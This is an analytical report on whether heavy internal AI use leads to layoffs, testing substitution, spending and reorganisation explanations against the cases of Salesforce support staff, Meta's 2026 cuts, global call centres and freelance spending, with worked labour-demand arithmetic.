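# Does heavy AI use inside a firm lead to layoffs? Substitution, spending and reorganisation as explanations

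## The question, the three explanations and the terms

In spring 2026 the internet security company Cloudflare and the social media company Meta, both heavy users of AI in their own work, announced large layoffs two weeks apart. Cloudflare's founders, Prince and Zatlyn, told staff in *Building for the future* that they were redesigning every team for AI and that the cuts were "not a cost-cutting exercise". *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending* (Wagner and Ford, 2026) reported a memo in which Meta's personnel chief cited efficiency and the need to "offset the other investments".

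Both companies used AI heavily. Cloudflare's founders said its AI use had risen by more than 600 percent in three months. Meta had added "AI-driven impact" to its performance reviews, Fortune (2026) reported. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard showing who among more than 85,000 colleagues used the most tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Token counts measure how much people run the software, but they don't show whether it did anybody's job.

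This report asks whether, and how, heavy internal AI adoption leads to layoffs. Internal AI adoption means a firm's use of AI in its own work, as distinct from building or selling it. Cloudflare and Meta also build AI products, so they are hard to generalise from.

### Three readings of the same layoffs

The substitution explanation is that firms cut staff because AI does tasks those people did. Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, gave this account when he cut 4,000 workers in February 2026. The Irish Times quoted him as saying that "a significantly smaller team" could do more with the company's tools. However, a tool that lets four programmers do the work of five removes a job only if the firm wants no more software than before. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) explains that a firm needs less labour for a given amount of software, but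 it may choose to produce more software, and it may also divide the work differently between junior and senior staff. The net effect on jobs could be positive or negative.

In the spending explanation, a firm lays people off to free money for AI, even if AI has not made it more productive. The money may go to subscriptions and usage fees, or to capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI". Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said more generally that the money for jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs themselves (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

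In the reorganisation explanation, a firm redesigns its roles and management layers around AI and replaces people instead of retraining them. Cloudflare's account comes closest to this. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that most of those laid off were "measurers", his word for staff in areas such as middle management, finance and auditing, and that the company had a record number of openings elsewhere (Angelo, 2026, *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*). Prince also argued that AI now measures an organisation better than the best employees can, so his account includes a substitution claim as well.

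That mixture is probably common. A finance department might lose a third of its staff because software now does much of the bookkeeping, because the company needs the salaries to pay for computing, and because the chief executive wanted fewer layers of management anyway. All three explanations are then true of the same layoff, and the hard part is to work out, for each cause, whether the firm would have made the cut without it.

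Some explanations for layoffs have little to do with AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), lists the reversal of pandemic over-hiring alongside automation and the wish to free cash for AI. Attributing layoffs to AI when they have other causes is known as AI washing. Firms have a motive to do this because efficiency is a more appealing explanation to investors than poor results.

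### Layoffs, attrition and posts left empty

A layoff is a dismissal that the employer starts for reasons other than the worker's conduct or performance. It is one kind of separation, a term for any departure from a firm, including firings, resignations and retirements. Headcount, the number of people a firm employs at a given date, follows from simple arithmetic:

headcount at the end of the year = headcount at the start + hires − separations

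A firm can shrink without dismissing anybody. It can rely on attrition, which means not replacing people who leave, or it can pay people to go. On the day of Meta's memo, Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 7 percent of its US staff, roughly 8,750 people. Meta combined about 8,000 layoffs with a decision not to fill another 6,000 open roles. Leaving those roles empty is not counted as a layoff and does not reduce headcount, but it limits growth.

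Public tallies therefore count only part of the adjustment. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, but, as Lichtenberg points out, such a figure leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink through attrition. The uncounted part seems to be the larger one among small businesses. In PYMNTS's *60% of Small Business AI Users Do More Without Adding Staff* (2026), full-time hires that owners decided not to make exceeded layoffs by 9.7 percentage points.

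Headcount can also rise over a period in which a firm lays people off. Cloudflare had about 5,500 employees at the end of March 2026 and then cut more than 1,100. On the earnings call that day, Prince guessed that the company would have more employees in 2027 than at any point in 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). Hires would have to exceed later departures by more than 1,100 for him to be right. If they did, a researcher who compared only the headcount in March 2026 with the headcount at some date in 2027 would see growth and miss the dismissal of a fifth of the staff.

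Layoffs affect people who already have jobs, while unfilled posts affect people looking for one, often their first. Earlier waves of automation had both effects. Raymond and Dillon contrast the Netherlands, where industrial automation displaced existing workers, with Germany, where robot adoption hurt young people entering the labour market. Evidence that AI reduces hiring therefore doesn't show that it causes layoffs, and AI may have affected employment even if a study finds no extra layoffs.

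### How researchers measure AI use

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In the latest results, which Lichtenberg reported on December 4, 2026, 25.0 percent of US establishments said they had, and 28.2 percent said they expect to use AI within six months.

Other measures are far higher. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8 percent of customers of Ramp, a company that processes corporate card and bill payments, paid for AI in October 2026. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites, alongside the Census figure, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of US executives in which the rate was already about 78 percent in November 2025. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that in the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 respondents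 in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function.

Part of the gap comes from counting firms instead of workers. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32 percent when firms were weighted by employment. The Atlanta Fed also weights its figure by employment. Weighting both figures this way closes 14 of the 60 points between them, and the rest must come from differences in who answered and what they were asked.

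Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to "any business function", according to U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so rates from before and after the change do not form one series. Ramp's customers lean towards technology firms, and more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. But payment records have a downward bias because they leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

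The yes-or-no adoption rate is of limited use for a question about layoffs, because it counts a firm where one marketer drafts emails with a chatbot the same as Cloudflare. Spending per employee shows how much such firms differ. In October 2026, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, firms in the top 10% spent $801, and those in the top 1% spent a median of $10,200.

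The definition of a "heavy adopter" therefore varies by study. Kharazian and colleagues count a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months, and as a high-intensity adopter if its spending per employee in those first months is in the top third of adopters. The high-intensity group spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month. That is about twice what the median firm spent in October 2026, and about 1/300 of what firms in the top 1% spent. Results for these heavy adopters may not apply to companies like Meta.

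Software licences show more precisely when a firm adopted AI. Raymond and Dillon used the records of GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform for storing and managing code, to see which of 5,414 multinational firms had bought its coding assistant, Copilot, and when. Firms that bought it generally licensed most of their technical staff. However, the records cover only one tool and contain little information about work outside software.

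Many studies measure AI exposure rather than adoption. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for. It is popular because researchers can assign a score to anyone with a job title. But, as Kharazian and colleagues object, two firms with identical staff get identical scores even if only one uses AI. Scores for what AI could do also far exceed actual use. One study they cite judged 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs feasible for AI but found meaningful use in only 33 percent.

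All the measures of actual adoption also have a selection problem. Firms that adopt AI were already different from other firms, and in both the Ramp and the GitHub data they had been hiring or growing faster. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore attribute to AI growth that was already under way before adoption.

### What each reading predicts

The three readings lead to different expectations on points that outsiders can at least partly check.

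| | Substitution | Spending | Reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which jobs go | Jobs whose main tasks AI now performs at that firm | Jobs that save the most money or matter least to current plans, whatever AI can do | Layers and support roles that the new design leaves out |
| Timing | After AI use has risen in the teams that lose staff | Close to a jump in AI spending, possibly before staff use AI much | Together with a redesign, often in one large cut |
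| Posts filled afterwards | Few, because AI keeps doing the work | Few while money is tight; the same posts may return later | Different posts, soon, and often with outside hires |
| Headcount a year later | Lower, unless cheaper output brings enough new demand | Lower for as long as AI spending squeezes the budget | Similar or higher, with a different mix of roles |
| Firms that use AI but do not build it | The same pattern, wherever use is heavy enough | A weak pattern, except where AI bills rival payroll | The same pattern, but only in firms that redesign their work |

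Headcount is the easiest of these tests to run and the least decisive. A firm that grows after adopting AI may still have replaced its customer service staff with software and used the savings to hire salespeople. What happens to the vacated posts is better evidence. If a company dismisses accountants and a year later advertises for accountants to do the same work, AI had probably not taken over that work, and a shortage of money is the more likely cause.

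However, job titles can mislead here. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes hiring for different jobs from changing the tasks within an existing job, two changes that look alike in occupational data. If a firm refills an "analyst" post after a layoff, it could be the old job or a new one under the old name, and only the task description would show which.

When a firm pays for AI by the token, use and spending rise in the same month, so the date of a layoff doesn't help distinguish substitution from spending as the cause. Timing is more useful at companies that build data centres, because they pay for construction long before the centres are in use.

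Firms that buy AI but don't build data centres offer a cleaner test of the spending explanation, and the size of their bills limits how widely it can apply. At $10,200 per employee per month, the typical firm in Ramp's top 1% pays about $122,000 a year for each person on its staff. That is close to the average salary of $125,683 that Kharazian and colleagues record at their high-intensity adopters, so AI could plausibly crowd out payroll at these firms. (Some of those tokens may run inside products that the firms sell, which would not be internal adoption.) A firm of 1,000 people that spends at the median rate pays about $196,000 a year, which is less than two such salaries and too little to explain laying off a hundred people.

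## When AI does work that employees did

AI can change how much work a firm takes on, who does which part of it and how much each person gets done. Raymond and Dillon combine these effects in an equation for any one group of staff, such as junior software engineers:

L = m × T / a

L is the labour the firm needs from the group, T is the firm's total volume of work, m is the share of that work given to the group, and a is the number of tasks one worker completes in a given time. If a firm has 1,000 tasks a month and gives 40 percent of them to junior engineers, who each finish 10 a month, it needs 40 junior engineers.

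AI can lower that number in two ways. It may help each junior engineer finish 12.5 tasks instead of 10, in which case 32 of them are enough. Or senior engineers may use AI for tasks they used to hand down, so that the juniors' share drops from 40 to 30 percent and the firm needs 30 of them. Against this, the firm may take on more projects, which raises T. Written as changes in logarithms, the equation becomes a sum:

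change in ln L = change in ln T (scale) + change in ln m (task reallocation) − change in ln a (productivity)

For small changes, the change in a logarithm is close to the percentage change. If the volume of work grows by 3 percent, the group's share of that work falls by 2 percent, and output per worker rises by 5 percent, then the firm needs about 4 percent less labour from the group.

The equation holds by definition, so it can't predict whether AI will reduce employment. It is useful mainly as a list of what one would have to know. Like most other researchers, Raymond and Dillon observe employment and hiring but none of the three terms on the right. Productivity can even fall if staff spend more time checking and debugging AI-written code than they save. Comparing two groups in the same firm, such as junior and senior engineers, removes the scale term because both groups share it. But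 managers hire with the future in mind, so a fall in hiring soon after a firm adopts AI may reflect what they expect AI to do rather than what it has done.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI raises output per worker by 25 percent. The same volume of work then needs 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the labour. If labour is the only cost, the cost of each unit also falls to 80 percent of what it was, and if the firm passes this on in its price, customers buy more. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Sales grow by a factor of 1.25^e, so the labour needed changes by a factor of

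1.25^e / 1.25 = 1.25^(e − 1)

The firm needs fewer people when e is below 1 and more when e is above 1. The middle column below shows the results if labour is the only cost. In the right-hand column, wages make up half the cost of each unit, so the price falls by only 10 percent.

| Price elasticity of demand (e) | Change in labour needed, wages are the whole cost | Change in labour needed, wages are half the cost |
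|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20% | −20% |
| 0.5 | −11% | −16% |
| 1 | 0% | −11% |
| 1.5 | +12% | −6% |

If wages are half of a firm's costs, the price elasticity of demand (e) has to exceed about 2.1 before a 25 percent productivity gain adds jobs. The threshold also rises if the firm keeps part of the saving as profit or if AI is expensive. An elasticity slightly above 1 is therefore not enough to support the common argument that cheaper work creates more work.

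Demand is also more elastic for one firm than for its whole industry. A firm that cuts its price before its rivals do can take their customers, so its sales may rise a lot. Once every firm has the same tool, no firm gains customers from the others, and only the industry's total demand matters. Early adopters could therefore grow even if AI eventually shrinks employment in their industry.

Departments that sell nothing, such as customer support or payroll, have no price for customers to respond to. A software company that makes its support cheaper does not receive many more questions about forgotten passwords, so e is probably close to zero. Sales may be different. In the interview where he discussed his smaller support staff, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, also said that over 26 years the company had built up 100 million sales leads that nobody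 had been free to call, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*. When so much work is waiting, higher output per worker can simply mean more calls.

### When needing fewer people leads to layoffs

A firm that needs 11 percent fewer people doesn't have to lay anyone off if enough employees leave anyway. Suppose it has 1,000 employees and 15 percent leave each year. After a year without hiring it would have 850, but it needs 890, so it has to hire 40. An outsider would see much less hiring than usual and no layoffs.

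The condition for layoffs follows from a subtraction:

layoffs needed = required fall in staff − people who leave anyway − people who move to other jobs in the firm

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the firm can adjust without dismissing anyone. If a share q of the staff leaves each year, a firm that hires nobody shrinks by 1 − (1 − q)^t over t years. When q is 15 percent, the firm shrinks by 15 percent after one year and about 28 percent after two. A firm can therefore absorb a large productivity gain through attrition if it is willing to wait, but not if it wants the savings this quarter.

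Layoffs also depend on where the work disappears. Suppose the same firm of 1,000 needs 110 fewer people, all in a support department of 200. Only about 30 of those 200 will leave within the year, so another 80 must move to other jobs in the firm or lose their jobs. Meanwhile, about 120 people leave other departments and have to be replaced. The firm may then dismiss and hire people in the same month, depending largely on whether support agents can do the open jobs.

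Firms have reason to prefer attrition to layoffs. They can't recover the money they spend recruiting and training an employee, so they may keep trained workers through a period when they have slightly too many. This idea goes back to the economist Walter Oi's 1962 work on labour as a quasi-fixed cost. Raymond and Dillon mention it as one possible reason why the firms they studied hired fewer technical staff but departures did not rise. The average firm in their study has 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month, or about 212 a year. If its technical headcount is otherwise steady, it could shrink that headcount by 11 percent in a year just by cutting hiring by a little over two-fifths.

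However, attrition can fall. People mostly resign when they have another job to go to, and Raymond and Dillon point out that employees have fewer outside openings when many firms slow their hiring at once. If the leaving rate in the example dropped from 15 to 8 percent, the firm would have to dismiss or move about 30 people to get from 1,000 to 890. Substitution could therefore slow hiring first and cause layoffs later, even if AI did not improve further.

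### Salesforce's support staff

Salesforce is the most cited case of AI replacing employees. In early 2025 it put Agentforce, its own product for building AI agents, on its customer help site to answer questions. Benioff said that year that about half of his roughly 9,000 support agents could move into other roles, such as finding new sales prospects, as Martin reports in *Half of Salesforce's 9,000 Customer Support Agents Could be "Redeployed"*. By early September he had said on a podcast that support had gone from 9,000 "heads" to about 5,000, "because I need less heads".

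The evidence that AI took over work here is fairly good. Mitchell (2025) reports in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that Benioff said AI agents had handled 1.5 million conversations and human staff about the same number, with nearly identical customer satisfaction. If we count the AI as another group that can take on work, the human share m has halved. With the same volume of questions and the same speed per person, 9,000 staff would become 4,500. The reported 5,000 is close to that, and a somewhat higher number makes sense because the AI passes the more complicated questions to people, and these take longer to answer.

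These numbers come from Salesforce, though, which sells Agentforce, and they have changed. Martin cites an early claim that the software resolved 85 percent of queries without human help, but Salesforce later put the rate at 63 percent. Mitchell also quotes a former employee who called the company's AI "not ready for primetime", and notes that a rival, ServiceNow, kept its headcount steady although AI handled 75 percent of its support queries. If both companies' figures are right, a similar shift of queries to AI led to a much smaller support department at Salesforce but no overall reduction in headcount at ServiceNow.

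Fortune (2025) reported that Salesforce had cut 4,000 support roles, and other outlets called the cuts layoffs, but Salesforce has not said how many people it dismissed. The company told TechRadar, however, that support cases had declined and that it no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles", meaning that it stopped replacing people who left. It also said that it had moved hundreds of employees to professional services, sales and customer success. It later wrote that the support team had shrunk "through attrition and redeployment".

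The attrition condition gives a rough check on this. At a leaving rate of 15 percent a year, about 900 of 9,000 people would have left between January and the end of August 2025. Even if the "hundreds" of transfers were as many as 900, the total would be 1,800, which leaves more than 2,000 people unexplained. Perhaps support staff leave much faster than that, the 9,000 dates from well before 2025, or both figures are less exact than they sound. Salesforce may also have dismissed many people and prefer not to say so.

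Official layoff notices don't settle the question either. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce cut 93 jobs in Washington state in September 2025 and gave notice of another 133 in Washington and California in August 2026. The 2026 filings do not mention AI, and the Washington jobs were mostly in engineering. But notices in two states would not cover support staff elsewhere, including abroad. Martin mentions a February 2025 report that Salesforce would cut more than 1,000 jobs, but does not say how many were in support.

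So the 4,000 is the reported fall in one department's headcount, and how much of it came from layoffs is unknown. The company did not shrink overall. Benioff put its workforce at about 75,000 in 2025, and Stan gives about 80,000 for August 2026. Salesforce was hiring heavily in sales, so these figures are consistent with substitution in support while the sales staff grew.

### Call centres worldwide

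If AI can take over half of a software company's support conversations, it should affect the call centre industry too. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, shows that it probably has, but modestly so far. Revelio finds that global call centre headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarter-ends since 2009, only the last eight show a fall from a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest.

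Revelio's comparison with other jobs makes it less likely that the decline in call centre employment has another cause, such as a general slowdown in office hiring. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move together with other office and administrative work. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, other white-collar employment kept growing while call centre employment stalled or shrank. Something specific to call centres must have changed, and AI is the obvious candidate. The large operators are trying to use it. TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of TaskUs has said that AI agents could lower the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

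*The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the opposite case. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, cites Philippine industry association figures showing that call centre employment in the country rose every year from 2016 through 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. He explains this with the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. In Slok's view, companies buy more call centre work as AI makes it cheaper, which means e is above 1 in the worked example.

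The Philippine figures don't establish that. Most of those ten years came before ChatGPT, and Philippine call centres could have grown by taking over work from richer countries, where Revelio finds that the decline began, even if the worldwide number of jobs fell. Revelio's data are less reliable for call centre staff in Asia, because they come mainly from LinkedIn profiles and, according to Raymond and Dillon, cover large firms and technical workers in North America and Europe best. But Revelio's evidence is still better for the global trend, because it covers more countries and runs to 2026.

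Rogelberg also cites a study led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 support agents by an average of 14 percent. If every call centre had made that gain and nothing else had changed, a 5.3 percent fall in employment would imply an e of about 0.6. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many call centres use such tools, and many now let AI answer customers directly. But it suggests that demand for support grows when support gets cheaper, though not enough to keep everyone employed.

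The decline since the peak has been about 2 percent a year. Attrition could easily absorb that across the industry as a whole, so layoffs would occur only where work disappeared much faster than average. The decline is also much smaller than estimates of what AI could do. The Brookings Institution judged that 86 percent of a customer service representative's tasks had high potential for automation. Revelio finds that half of the former call centre workers in the middle-income countries who moved to another job went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher.

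### Why freelancers are easier to replace

A firm can cut its spending on freelancers without waiting for anyone to resign. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used this to look for substitution in payment records from Ramp, the payments company where Stevens works and the source of some of the adoption figures above. The records show what each firm paid to online labour marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025.

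The study covers firms that bought freelance work in the first half of 2022. Stevens sorted them into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces, reasoning that firms that spent more on freelancers had more to gain from trying AI. He then used a difference-in-differences comparison to test whether the firms that relied most on freelancers changed their spending more after ChatGPT came out than the firms that relied on them least.

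They did. By the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending that went to the marketplaces had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one, and the share that went to the two AI companies had risen by 0.8 points more. From these estimates Stevens concludes that the most exposed firms spent about $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less on online labour. The next group spent $0.30 more, although that result was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure lies somewhere in between. (Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and the cost saving of 20 to 25 times that the paper also states implies $0.04 to $0.05, so "a few cents" is as precise as one should be.)

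The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The most exposed firms were already spending unusually much on freelancers in late 2021, and Stevens acknowledges that the groups may have been following different trends before ChatGPT. Choosing firms by their freelance spending in one quarter adds to this problem, because some will have been in the middle of a large one-off project, such as a new website, and their spending would have dropped afterwards even without AI. The ratio includes that drop as if AI had replaced the work, which makes AI look cheaper than it is. The study also leaves out AI from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the cost of engineers who build and run AI systems in-house.

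Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of all spending in the sample fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. Even if AI caused the whole decline in freelance spending, most of the money for AI must have come from somewhere else or paid for something new.

Still, one would expect substitution to appear first among freelancers. A typical marketplace job is a single task with a written brief and a finished product, such as a translation or a logo, and people give work to chatbots in roughly the same way. An employee usually does several kinds of work, some of which depend on knowing the firm. If AI takes over a fifth of a copywriter's work, a firm that buys articles one at a time can buy a fifth fewer, while a firm with one copywriter on staff still has that copywriter, now with a free day each week. It is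 also easier to stop using a freelancer, because the firm can just not place the next order, with no notice period or severance pay.

None of this appears in layoff figures, because a freelancer who loses a client was never part of the firm's headcount and is not counted as a separation. Stevens chose to study online labour because its tasks suit automation, so his results do not show how readily firms replace employees. He also makes no claim about total employment, which could rise if firms hire enough people to put AI to work. Other research he cites found that demand on online labour platforms fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills like writing and translation, but held steady or grew for machine-learning programming and chatbot development.

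### Why competing firms might automate too much

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) examine what happens when all firms in a market replace workers with AI at once to cut costs. They argue that laid-off workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce spending. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages, but the loss of that worker's spending is spread across all firms, so its competitors bear most of it.

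In their model, N identical firms each have a fixed number of tasks and one worker per task. A firm saves s, the wage minus the cost of AI, on each task it automates, and each further task is harder to integrate, at a rate k. A worker who loses a job replaces a share η of the lost wage w, through a new job or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore destroys demand worth

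ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

of which the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N. It goes on automating until it has replaced a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its workers. If the firms could agree on a common level to maximise their total profit, they would stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of competitors and disappears for a monopolist.

The paper's example has seven firms, a wage of $1 per task, AI that costs $0.30 per task, k = 1, workers who spend half their income on the firms' products, and displaced workers who recover 30 percent of their pay. The saving s is $0.70 and the lost demand ℓ is $0.35, of which each firm bears $0.05. Every firm then automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all of them would earn more if they stopped at 35 percent. Automation adds about 6 cents of profit per dollar of the original wage bill at 35 percent, and less than 2 cents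 at 65 percent. No firm can gain by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales and it would give up some of its own savings.

If integration costs nothing (k = 0) and the saving is smaller than the lost demand, firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. With AI at $0.70 per task, for example, every firm replaces all its workers and loses 5 cents per dollar of the original wage bill. This result depends on AI being expensive. At $0.30 per task, with k still at zero, full automation also gives the highest joint profit, so the firms' owners face no dilemma.

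How much of this applies to actual firms depends mostly on λ and η. A λ of 0.5 means that workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them. That is far too high for any single industry. Salesforce's support agents, for example, do not spend half their pay on business software. With λ at 0.01, the firms would automate only about 1 percent more than is best for them jointly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single sector understates the problem, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. This is a fair point, but it turns the trap into a shortfall of demand across the whole economy, and the model leaves out the ways governments and central banks can respond to such a shortfall.

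The assumed η of 0.3 is also pessimistic for people who find new work. Many of the former call centre workers in Revelio's data took lower pay, but few of those with new jobs can have taken a 70 percent cut. Average income recovery would be lower than these figures for job changers suggest, because some people stay unemployed. If displaced workers recovered 90 percent of their income on average, ℓ would drop from $0.35 to $0.05, and the seven firms would automate about 4 percentage points too much instead of 30. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

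Changing the model's other assumptions does not eliminate the gap. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. If they spend half, the gap in the seven-firm example narrows from 30 to about 26 percentage points. Falling wages reduce the incentive to automate, but each firm still ignores the demand its rivals lose when it automates. If AI also raises output per task, the gap widens because every firm automates partly to win customers from the others, though in the end none of them does.

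For the question of layoffs, the most doubtful assumption in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is that each automated task means one dismissed worker. Nobody in the model resigns or moves to another department, and firms never create new tasks for people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Salesforce's 4,000 support agents as an example of the scale of replacement, although the company attributes the decline in support staff to attrition and transfers. The model can't show that AI leads to layoffs, because the model assumes it does. It offers an explanation of why firms might keep replacing workers even if they could all see the harm to their own sales.

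Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a way to test the theory. Cheaper production should normally raise profits, so if profits fell across an industry while its firms were laying off many people, the trap would be a plausible explanation. They expect to see this first in industries with many competitors, such as customer support, and they concede that displacement is not yet large enough for it to be visible.

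## When money moves from payroll to AI

A firm can also lay people off to pay for AI that has not yet taken over anyone's work. Meta is the best-documented case, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave staff this reason and the company publishes detailed financial accounts.

### Meta's reasons for 8,000 layoffs

Meta's personnel chief, Janelle Gale, announced the 8,000 layoffs and 6,000 unfilled roles in a memo on April 23, 2026, about four weeks before the layoffs took effect. She wrote that the cuts would make the company more efficient and "offset the other investments we're making" (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*). Six days after the memo, Meta raised its 2026 capital expenditure forecast from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, nearly twice what it spent in 2025. On that day's earnings call, the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that a leaner company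 would move faster and help offset this spending (Meta, 2026).

Zuckerberg was more direct at a staff meeting on April 30. Katie Paul of Reuters reported that he named computing infrastructure and "people-oriented things" as the company's two major cost centres. He said that investing more in one left less capital for the other, so Meta had to "take down the size of the company somewhat". He added that the cuts were unrelated to AI agents or the new team structure, and that getting staff to work more efficiently with AI was "not the thing that's driving layoffs".

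So Zuckerberg gave the spending explanation and ruled out the other two. But on the earnings call the day before, he had told investors that one or two people were now building in a week what used to take dozens of people months, and had spoken of "streamlining our teams so they aren't bigger than they need to be". When an analyst asked how much of the 10 percent cut came from AI efficiencies, Li did not give a share. She said that Meta did not know its optimal size, wanted to use AI tools to build more products, and was also investing heavily in infrastructure.

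Other evidence contradicts Zuckerberg's denial. In March, people familiar with the plans had already told Reuters that the layoffs would offset the cost of AI and prepare for more automation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026). In August, a Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), reported that the May layoffs were the first of two waves in a plan called Project OT (Organisation Transformation), which Zuckerberg and his senior managers had drawn up in January. AI was to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and executives considered scenarios that would shrink many teams by as much as 60 percent.

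Meta was also reorganising. Two days before the layoffs, Gale told staff that 7,000 people would move to AI projects and that many units would adopt flatter structures with smaller teams, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026). Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that Meta confirmed Project OT existed and described a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priority areas. Meta also said that it had never intended to carry out every scenario and that moving people to other jobs was always an option.

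Zuckerberg may have meant that the May layoffs would have gone ahead even without AI agents. That may be true, but he also had a reason to emphasise the cost of data centres. Meta had begun recording employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train its agents, and many employees feared they were training their own replacements, so an explanation based on spending was less alarming.

### What happened when the money got tighter

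The second half of 2026 is a rough test of the spending explanation. The night before the May layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave, which Meta had scheduled for November. He then told the remaining staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year".

Meanwhile, Meta's AI spending kept rising. The company raised the lower end of its capital expenditure forecast to $130 billion in July and to $135 billion in October. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, turned negative in the third quarter. If AI spending alone had determined the size of the job cuts, Meta should have gone ahead with the second wave or made it bigger.

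The case for substitution had weakened. Politis cites internal data showing that code changes to internal platforms had risen by 220 percent in a year, but changes that reached users had risen by only 36 percent. Major technical and security incidents had risen by 40 percent, and the time staff spent resolving them by 70 percent. In July Zuckerberg told employees that agents had not "accelerated" as fast as he had expected, though he predicted improvement within three to six months.

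Reuters could not establish why he changed course. The staff revolt may have mattered as much as the weak results, since favourable answers in Meta's internal morale survey had dropped from 74 to 55 percent. Still, the planned cuts seem to have depended at least partly on what Meta expected its agents to be able to do.

### How much AI can 8,000 salaries buy?

In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) recorded $13.69 billion of share-based pay for the first half of the year. Spread over roughly 77,000 employees, that is about $178,000 each, or $356,000 at an annual rate. Salaries, cash bonuses and benefits add to this, but a small number of very highly paid AI researchers probably raise the average. An estimate of roughly $500,000 a year for each dismissed employee therefore seems reasonable, though it may be too high.

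8,000 × $500,000 = $4 billion a year

The midpoint of Meta's October forecast for capital expenditure is $140 billion, so the savings from the layoffs would cover about 3 percent of it, or ten days of spending. If the 6,000 unfilled roles would have cost the same per person, leaving them empty saves another $3 billion and raises the share covered to 5 percent. Even dismissing every employee would cover less than a third of the year's capital expenditure.

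The result does not depend much on the assumed $500,000. In April Meta expected total expenses of $162–169 billion in 2026, including non-staff costs such as depreciation and electricity. Even if all of it went to staff, 8,000 average employees would cost about $17 billion, or 12 percent of the capital expenditure.

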